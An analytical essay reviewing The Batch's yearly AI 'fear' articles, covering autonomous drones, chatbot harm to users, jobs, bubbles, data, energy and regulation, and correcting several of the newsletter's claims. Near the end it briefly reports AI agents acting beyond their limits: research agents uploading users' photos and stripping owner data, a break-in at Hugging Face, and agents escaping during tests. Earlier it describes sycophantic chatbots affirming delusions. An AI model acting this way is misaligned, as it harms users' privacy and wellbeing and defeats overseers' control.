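The 2021 article "Killer Robots Are Here" warned of weapons that would hit the wrong targets, attack people who had surrendered and leave nobody accountable. Its main evidence came from Libya, where The Batch said government forces had "reportedly" used autonomous quadcopters against retreating insurgents the previous spring. It said the drones found their targets using face and object recognition.

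The claim comes from a report that accompanied the UN Panel of Experts on Libya's *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). A Red Cross teaching case, the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reproduces the passage and dates the offensive to March 2020. A reader in October 2021 would have thought it happened a year later. According to the panel, drones "or" autonomous weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 hunted down convoys and retreating troops. The panel said the weapons were programmed to be able to attack without a data connection to an operator, which doesn't establish that any of them chose and killed a person by itself.

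Other accounts give reasons for doubt. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the law professor Hitoshi Nasu noted that the panel didn't say for certain that unsupervised drones had killed anyone. The manufacturer denied that its drones had attacked autonomously in Libya, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, though it had an obvious interest in denying it. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), concluded that it was "impossible to say" whether this was the first real case. If the drones only locked onto moving objects on video, they resembled existing heat-seeking missiles. The manufacturer advertised face recognition. The Batch was right to write "reportedly", but its headline and description of the drones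 went beyond the evidence.

The Batch said it wasn't too late for an international ban, "but the door is closing fast", and wanted engineers to help draw a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons. Such a line would still be very hard to enforce. UNIDIR pointed out that an autonomous drone looks just like one with a pilot, and that even taking it apart may not reveal what it can do.

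Thirty countries supported a ban in 2021, but China, Russia and the United States had blocked it. Two months after the article, The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and others had stopped any move toward binding rules at a UN conference.

By 2025, The Batch had concluded that autonomous lethal weapons "are here". It had much better evidence than before, but it mixed autonomous weapons with ordinary remote-controlled ones. Commanders in Ukraine credited drones with up to 70 to 80 percent of casualties, but that figure includes remote-controlled drones. The armed speedboat in the article had human pilots. Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers in June 2025 is more relevant, because Ukrainian security officials said AI took over when some of the 117 drones lost contact with their pilots. Small swarms that coordinate their own attacks after a person picks the target are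 also more relevant.

The 2025 article also suggested that careful design of these weapons might reduce civilian deaths, and that cheap drones could deter large countries from invading small ones. Nasu had already argued the first point more fully. A drone that picks out individual fighters might kill fewer bystanders than artillery, especially if commanders use it only where they expect no civilians. But he doubted that image recognition could identify soldiers who are unconscious or trying to surrender. The 2025 article describes Russian soldiers surrendering to a ground drone by holding up cardboard signs, which presumably worked partly because people were watching the video.

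The argument about deterrence is weaker. Drones have helped Ukraine defend itself, but Russia responded by making 1.5 million of its own in a year, and the article warned that low prices would help terrorists get them. Any deterrent effect seems to come mainly from the drones being cheap and numerous, so Ukraine could have much of that benefit with a person approving each strike.

Diplomats have made some progress since then. In March 2026 the chair of the UN talks, Robert in den Bosch, told Al-Monitor (2026) that they would realistically miss the secretary-general's 2026 deadline for a binding treaty. By August, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026), over 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the draft text. On September 4 the expert group adopted its final report by consensus. A transcript from the United Nations (2026) describes the agreed text as elements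 of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which leaves open whether the instrument would be binding. The next step was a review conference that could start negotiations on a binding protocol. Reaching Critical Will's *Seventh CCW Review Conference* lists it for November 16 to 20.

A state can be ready to negotiate without supporting a ban, so the 70 states ready to negotiate aren't directly comparable with the 30 that supported a ban in 2021. In den Bosch expects that some countries may write a separate treaty elsewhere if the conference route fails. Supporters of a landmine ban did that in the 1990s, but several European countries have recently left that treaty because of threats from Russia.

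### Chatbots that harm their users

In 2023, The Batch covered the fear that language models would give people bad information. It said that the models "may already have claimed their first victims", but none of its three cases included a death or injury. AI-written guides on Amazon misidentified poisonous mushrooms, a New Zealand supermarket's recipe bot suggested a mixture that produces toxic gas, and an eating disorder charity withdrew a bot that had told a user with anorexia to keep losing weight. The Batch was fairly reassuring because developers were learning to align models with human preferences, partly by training them on people's ratings of their answers.

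The article missed the harm a chatbot can do without giving false information. In March 2023, the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* had reported the suicide of a man who had spent weeks confiding in a chatbot. The concern was that the chatbot had gone along with his despair.

The Batch turned to harmful chatbots in 2025, describing people who came to believe, after long conversations with chatbots, that they were living in a simulation or had made great scientific discoveries. One man spent three weeks in a psychiatric ward. The article also reported the suicides of two boys, aged 14 and 16. The older boy's family sued OpenAI, alleging that it had removed safeguards, and the younger boy's mother sued the companion service Character.AI. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her case in January 2026, so the court never ruled on whether the chatbot had caused her son's death.

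The two articles are hard to reconcile. The 2023 article presented training on human preferences as part of the solution. The 2025 article blamed models that were too agreeable, and noted that OpenAI had withdrawn an update that April for excessive flattery. OpenAI explained that it had given weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. People often like hearing that they are right, so a method that teaches a model to refuse dangerous recipes can also teach it to agree with a delusion.

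According to the 2025 issue, the problem "has affected very few people as far as anyone knows". The article quoted the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre, who thought such cases were rare and more likely among people with existing mental health problems. But two days before the issue came out, OpenAI had published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which contained the first large-scale figures. It estimated that in a given week about 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15 percent seemed heavily attached to the chatbot emotionally. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others.

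These numbers don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many would have been ill or suicidal anyway, and some may have found the conversations helpful. But the numbers make "very few" hard to defend as more than a guess, because even a tiny share of users is a very large number of people, and nobody had measured how often the chatbot made things worse.

Two weeks later The Batch (2025) covered the figures and made two mistakes. It combined suicidal intent and emotional attachment into a single group of 0.15 percent. It also compared this group with the 5.3 percent of Americans who had suicidal thoughts in 2024, and called the American rate "far higher". But the 0.15 percent is a weekly rate, while the 5.3 percent covers a year. If the same users showed signs of suicidal intent every week, the yearly rate would also be 0.15 percent. If they were different people each week, it would be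 52 × 0.15, or 7.8 percent. The real figure is somewhere in between and could be above or below 5.3 percent. Having a suicidal thought is also much more common than telling a chatbot about a plan.

The same article reports that in OpenAI's tests, an updated model gave the desired response in 91 percent of conversations about suicide, up from 77 percent, and that Character.AI decided to end open-ended chats for users under 18. The Halloween article had mainly recommended more contact with other people. That is sensible for most readers but probably difficult for someone already deep in a delusion, whereas changes to the product don't depend on the user's judgement.

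### Jobs and art

In 2019 The Batch saw "little reason to worry in the short term" about mass unemployment. It relied mainly on a 2017 McKinsey Global Institute report, which it said projected that automation would replace fewer than 5 percent of the global workforce by 2030. The Batch seems to have misread the report. McKinsey estimated that existing technology could fully automate about 5 percent of *occupations*, but that automation could displace around 15 percent of the global workforce, or 400 million people, between 2016 and 2030. The correct figure wouldn't have justified panic, since McKinsey expected most displaced workers to find other work, but it gives little support for telling people not to worry.

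The 2021 article on art was less confident. It said the most compelling AI art still needed people to select and arrange the output, and added that "tomorrow is up for grabs". Two years later, the newsletter listed concept art for the game developer Blizzard and an image on a Bloomsbury book cover among the work machines were already doing.

By 2023, The Batch's view on jobs had become a slogan: AI probably won't replace workers, but workers who use AI will probably replace those who don't. It supported this with a government list of 11 occupations at risk of automation, including translators. Nine of the 11 had grown between 2008 and 2018. But the data end four years before ChatGPT, so they can't show how language models affect translators.

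The slogan is also less comforting than it sounds, because somebody still loses a job. Suppose AI lets each worker in a team of 100 do 50 percent more. The team's old output now takes 67 people, and the other 33 keep their jobs only if customers want 50 percent more. Learning to use AI may help you be one of the 67, but it doesn't change how many jobs there are.

The 2024 article applied much the same reasoning to programmers. The Batch concluded that coding tools "amplify rather than automate the developer's core skills", and that specifying programs, working with colleagues and understanding business needs would remain human tasks "for now". It expected developers who mastered both coding and AI to "thrive".

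This is out of date as a description of writing code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates each model by the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On its coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested, and they are improving on tasks that are hard to score. By early 2026 Ng himself had long stopped reading the code his AI tools generated, according to a summary on the blog gu-log. In October, Latent Space's *Anthropic ends Coding Interviews* reported a change in hiring under the line "Since coding is solved, why code for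 the job?" Anthropic sells a coding model, so its hiring isn't typical, but the company would presumably still test for writing code if that were still the scarce skill.

The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, and deciding what a customer needs isn't such a task, so this part of the 2024 verdict may still be right. But it is a much smaller claim than the one about core skills, because a company may need fewer people to decide what to build than it once needed to build it.

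Evidence about employment is less clear than evidence about ability. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied payroll records covering millions of American workers. By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had held steady. Across occupations, the losses for young workers were concentrated where people used AI to automate work rather than to assist with it. Higher interest rates and earlier overhiring may explain part of the decline, although the pattern remained among workers within the same firm. The records also end before most of the improvement that METR measured.

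In 2019 the newsletter had recommended advice from Brynjolfsson and his co-author to work with machines, not against them. His later findings suggest that this advice has been easier to follow for people who already had experience. Yet in November 2025 Ng reassured an 18-year-old in his Batch letter who feared there would be no meaningful work left by the time he graduated. Ng told him there would be plenty for decades and said it was "the best time ever to join our field". Ng may be right about the decades, but the payroll data give someone that age a good reason to ask about the first few years.

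## Money, data, energy and regulation

Almost a third of the fear articles from 2019 to 2025 are about something harming AI, such as investors losing patience or lawmakers passing strict rules, rather than AI harming people. These articles were uncommon at first and became much more frequent after 2022.

| Year | Threats to AI development | Share of that year's articles |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A collapse in funding | 1 of 6 |
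| 2020 | The cost of giant models; national rivalries | 2 of 5 |
| 2021 | None | 0 of 5 |
| 2022 | A chip shortage | 1 of 5 |
| 2023 | Vanishing training data; hype and a bubble | 2 of 5 |
| 2024 | Regulation; meaningless benchmarks; synthetic data | 3 of 5 |
| 2025 | An investment bubble; shrinking web data | 2 of 4 |

That makes 4 of 21 articles in the first four years and 7 of 14 in the next three. A few articles could be classified either way. A burst bubble would hurt ordinary savers as well as AI companies, and the 2020 article on unfair outcomes is partly about people losing confidence in the technology. Reclassifying both would change the counts to 5 of 21 and 6 of 14, which is still a rise. The newsletter's own categories don't resolve the classification, since The Batch files regulation, lethal drones and chatbot delusions together under "Tech & Society".

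Some of the rise reflects real events. AI companies attracted far more money, lawsuits and legislation after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. But the editors still chose whose problems to present as fears. A newsletter for novelists could have covered the same lawsuits under the fear that AI companies would take novelists' books.

### Winter, hype and bubble

The 2019 article on funding was about a possible third "AI winter", a long period in which money and research shrink. In the first, British agencies cut their support after a critical 1973 report by James Lighthill. In the second, in the late 1980s, personal computers destroyed the market for the expensive machines that then ran most AI.

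The Batch saw "little sign of impending winter" in 2019. Venture funds had put $9.3 billion into AI startups in 2018, over 70 percent more than the year before. AI was also earning money, and research depended less than ever on governments. The forecast was right, but the reduced dependence on governments offers limited reassurance, because a few companies and their lenders could now end a research program, as a few officials could in 1973.

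"Hype Overshoots Reality", in The Batch's *Feel the Fear!*, returned to the subject. Investors had put $14.1 billion into generative AI startups in the first half of 2023, compared with $2.5 billion in all of 2022. The article did not mention that about $10 billion of the 2023 total came from Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. It did report that ChatGPT had been losing users that spring, but the loss turned out to matter very little, since ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users two years later.

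The Batch's reassurance itself contained some hype. It said generative AI had already attracted "billions of users", when ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot, had about 100 million a week. It also cited a McKinsey estimate that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. That estimate doesn't address the fear that AI companies wouldn't cover their costs, because a technology can be very valuable to its users while competition keeps its sellers' profits low, as has happened with airlines.

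By 2025 the sums were much larger, and "The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust" took the danger more seriously, but it misdescribed two deals behind the boom. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI built data centers. The Batch reported that Nvidia had "invested $100 billion in OpenAI". In February 2026 Nvidia committed $30 billion to an OpenAI funding round in place of the larger plan. AMD, Nvidia's rival, had given OpenAI the right to buy up to about 10 percent of its shares for a cent each, if OpenAI installed enough AMD chips and AMD's share price rose far enough. The Batch reported that OpenAI had already taken a 10 percent stake.

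The worry about circular deals made sense anyway. Suppose Nvidia buys $10 billion of OpenAI's shares and OpenAI spends all the money on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia records $10 billion in sales, but it has in effect traded chips for shares. This is fine as long as the shares hold their value. But if demand for AI falls, Nvidia's sales and the value of its investments fall at the same time.

Much of the industry now depends on Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026, and The Batch's *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s IPO* said the company both funds and supplies the world's AI companies. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #196* that the market then dropped so much that President Trump intervened to reinstate Huang.

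The 2025 verdict relied on a study of 51 innovations from the 19th and 20th centuries, 37 of which had led to bubbles. The numbers match *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018), by Alina Sorescu and colleagues, which covered major innovations from 1825 to 2000. The study is decent evidence that bubbles are normal, but poor evidence for the verdict's comforting claim that society gets something valuable after the crash, because a list of major innovations leaves out the ones that failed.

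It is still unclear whether AI companies can earn back what they spend. The Batch cited an estimate by the consultants Bain & Co. that the industry would need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and lost a great deal of money, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) put Anthropic's revenue at $17 billion. At that rate, the two companies would take in $108 billion a year, about 5 percent of Bain's figure. Other companies also sell AI, but to reach the figure alone, these two would have to double their revenue every year for four years. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in the past year, so this isn't impossible.

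The weakest part of the 2025 article is its argument that a crash might not spread through the economy. The argument comes from Jeff Bezos, who described AI as an industrial phenomenon rather than one based on finance and banking. Bezos founded Amazon, which rents out computers for AI and has invested billions in Anthropic. The Bank of England takes a very different view. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread to others.

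The 2025 article included some of this evidence. It mentioned "complex financial instruments" with risks that are hard to foresee, but left them out of its verdict. A crash could be painful even without a banking crisis. According to the article, Americans hold around 30 percent of their wealth in stocks. If prices fell by half, as they nearly did between 2000 and 2002, Americans would lose about 15 percent of their wealth.

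### Whose data?

In 2023 The Batch asked what would happen if free training data became "off-limits". Artists, authors, programmers and a record company were suing AI developers, and Reddit and Stack Overflow had begun charging for their data. The Batch called the creators' worries understandable and expected the law to develop case by case.

That was a good prediction. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for AI companies on training. One found that Anthropic could train on books it had bought but had no right to keep a library of pirated ones, and the company later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. The other ruled for Meta, in a case the 2023 article had listed, because the authors suing it had made weak arguments, but he thought that training on copyrighted work without permission would often be illegal.

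Four months later, The Batch took a firmer position, writing that data on the open web "should be fair game for AI training". "Web Data Diminishes" describes developers' fear that they might have to pay for good data or do without. Yet most of the victims in its horror stories are publishers. Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for open-source software, received a $5,000 bill after one AI company's crawler, a program that copies web pages, downloaded 73 terabytes. Wikipedia found that crawlers caused most of a surge in its traffic, while AI models trained on its text were reducing the number of human visitors.

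The Batch recommended crawling less often, respecting paywalls and paying for some data. These steps would help with bandwidth bills, but they wouldn't help Wikipedia replace the volunteers and donors it fears losing. Losing them would eventually hurt developers who rely on Wikipedia, too.

The article may also have understated how fast the web was closing to crawlers. It said that the share of regularly updated sites asking crawlers to stay away had risen from about 1 percent to 5 percent in a year. Those numbers resemble the ones for all the text in a popular web dataset. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, found that about 5 percent of that text had become fully off limits. For the most actively maintained sources, the figure was 28 percent.

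"AI Bites the Hand That Feeds It", from 2026, is about developers, scientists and businesses who give private work to AI tools and fear that the tools' makers will exploit or leak it. Two of its cases are disputes over scientific credit.

The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge spent most of a year using OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude on the $1 million problem of whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down. On September 8, a day after they posted proofs about related equations, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the problem. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their Codex sessions. According to The Batch, OpenAI first called this "unlikely", then ruled out any influence from what the pair had typed over the preceding two months. Buckmaster, who had opted out of training, didn't believe the denial.

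OpenAI's second statement makes a firm claim about two months but doesn't cover the rest of the year. If the company honored the opt-out, it could have said so for the whole period. But its agents could have benefited without any training on the drafts. People at OpenAI had heard rumors about the pair's work, and knowing that a famous problem is about to be solved is a good reason to devote computing power to it. Alpöge also works at Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, so both sides have a stake in the dispute. The public statements neither show nor rule out that OpenAI took the mathematicians' ideas.

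The other dispute involves Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, whose team had spent four years studying enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria and had shared unpublished drafts with Claude. In late September Anthropic presented a discovery by its own Claude agents, and Mestre says it is the system his team was studying. The company replied that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts". That denial is broader than OpenAI's and a little puzzling, because since 2025 Anthropic's consumer terms have let it train on chats unless users switch the setting off. Presumably the company meant the model behind the discovery. Two groups can find the same enzymes independently, and a comparison of Mestre's drafts with the agents' working notes would be better evidence than either side's statement.

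OpenAI acknowledged a leak reported in the same article, in which its research agents uploaded 53 pictures belonging to ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. The company removed most of them but couldn't notify the owners, because the agents had stripped out the account information.

A fair reason to treat these users better than publishers is that their drafts are private, while web pages are public. But both groups have much the same complaint, that a company took their work and used it to compete with them. The newsletter's readers build software, so they went from being mostly the people who wanted the data in 2025 to being the people who had it in 2026. The 2026 issue's other two fears are "Witch Hunts" and "the Mummy's Curse".

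### Electricity, chips and other shortages

The 2024 article "AI Burns All the Energy" is mainly about two harms from AI, power shortages and carbon emissions. Utilities were reviving coal plants to meet demand, and Google's emissions in 2023 were 48 percent higher than in 2019. But the article's main forecast is garbled. The Batch cited Goldman Sachs as predicting that data centers' electricity needs would grow 160 percent from 2023 to 2030, with AI causing about one-fifth of the growth, or 200 terawatt-hours a year. Data centers used roughly 400 terawatt-hours in 2023, so 160 percent growth would add about 640 terawatt-hours, and one-fifth of that is only about 128. Goldman's "one-fifth" was AI's share of all data center demand in 2028, not of the growth.

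The International Energy Agency's newer projection has a similar total but a much larger role for AI. Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026) reported that they would use 1,000 by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase. AI would therefore add almost 390 terawatt-hours in five years, nearly twice the figure in the Halloween article.

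Even so, 1,000 terawatt-hours is only about 3 percent of the world's electricity, so AI isn't about to "suck energy resources dry", in the words of the article's opening question. The problem is local. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland need far more power than the grids there can supply, though the agency expects that companies won't build all of them. As a remedy, the writers suggested that AI can also save energy and help capture carbon, but they didn't estimate how much, so readers can't tell how much of the new demand the savings would offset.

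The 2022 chip article warned that conflict over Taiwan could cut off chip supplies. The Batch's *Happy Halloween!* sensibly added that a shortage would be "the least scary thing" about such a war. Demand caused a shortage within a year anyway.

In 2020, The Batch concluded that only the best models were getting expensive to train. It noted that the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard had fallen from $2,523 to $13 in a year. The pattern still roughly holds, though cheaper training for other models doesn't help an academic who wants to study the most capable ones.

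The same issue predicted that rivalry would split researchers into national cliques. Governments have done much to divide access to hardware along national lines. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, and in November 2026 it closed a loophole that had let Chinese companies use Nvidia's chips, as Rike and Buchanan reported.

To address benchmark questions leaking into training data, The Batch suggested keeping the questions on private servers or planting unique strings of text in them. If a model can repeat one of these strings, it was trained on the test. Keeping the questions private is safer, but outsiders then have to trust whoever runs the test.

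### From wanting regulation to fearing it

In 2021 the newsletter worried that governments were doing too little. "Don't Be Evil" described Facebook exempting politicians and celebrities from its moderation rules, and Google parting with two leaders of its AI ethics team. The Batch concluded that some technology giants had shown they couldn't restrain themselves, which strengthened the case for regulation. It complained that government efforts had so far been "more bark than bite". It also reported criticism that the European Union's proposed AI law defined risk too narrowly and had no good way to hold companies accountable.

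The 2022 article on chemical weapons described how researchers at a pharmaceutical company had shown that a model made for drug discovery could also propose toxic chemicals, including known weapons. Although proposing a chemical is far from making one, The Batch favored testing all new models and restricting dangerous ones. It acknowledged that this approach might miss unforeseen threats and that countries outside an agreement could ignore it.

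Two years later, after Ng had attacked licensing in his 2023 letter, regulation itself was presented as the fear. "Innovation Dies" warned that red tape would stifle AI's benefits. Its examples of harmful regulation included the final version of the European law that critics had once thought too weak. It called for governments to restrict "applications, not the underlying technology".

Their main example was SB 1047, a California bill on the largest models. The Batch called its defeat "a narrow escape" but got several details wrong:

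- The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations *and* over $100 million to train. The article said "or", which would have covered more models.
- The writers said developers would be liable for unintended harms such as thefts and cyberattacks. The bill's central duty was to take reasonable care against "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as an attack on infrastructure.
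- They called the required "kill switch" a problem for open-weights models, which anyone can copy. The final text applied the shutdown rule only to copies that the developer controlled.
- Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, not in October. He did object that it ignored how people use a model, but he also wrote that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

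The critics still had a point about open models. A developer's duty of care extended to many modified versions of its model, but a developer can't supervise copies that other people control.

The section on Europe has similar problems. Its examples of harm from the AI Act include Meta withholding some features of Llama 3 and Apple delaying its AI features. But Meta's concern was privacy law, as the article noted, and Apple had blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The article also expected an international treaty on AI and human rights to take effect by the end of 2024, but too few countries ratified it in time.

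There is a good argument for regulating applications. The same model can help a student with homework and a swindler with a fraudulent email, so the harm depends largely on the use. Agencies that already oversee lending or medicine can recognize harm in their fields. A limit of 10^26 operations regulates models by size, but a small specialized model can be more dangerous than a large general one. Holding developers responsible for every use could also stop them from publishing open models.

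But rules about uses only restrain people who obey them. Chemical weapons are already illegal, so another law against using AI to make them would do almost nothing about the fear that The Batch considered justified in 2022. The 2021 article on foundation models raises another objection. Products inherit the flaws of the model they are built on, and The Batch thought it impractical to expect every user to audit that model fully. If a thousand companies build on one model, checking it once takes less work than having each company check it, and the model's developer knows the most about it.

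The newsletter's scheme is even harder to apply to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents were running on unreleased models during a test and there was no commercial application to regulate. Regulating applications works well for hiring software but poorly for weapons or escaped agents.

The Batch had warned that California might pass a modified bill, and on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not require a kill switch. It took effect in January 2026, and California's AI companies have released stronger models at a rapid pace since then. This shows that a state can regulate developers without stopping innovation, though it doesn't prove SB 1047 would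 have been harmless. In November 2026, California also sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, according to Rike and Buchanan.

The European Union has moved to delay some AI rules and enforce others. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, which regulate applications. The rules for general-purpose models went ahead, and The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026) reported that the Commission had gained the power to enforce them. In December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had escaped during tests. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers think the act's research exemption covers such tests.
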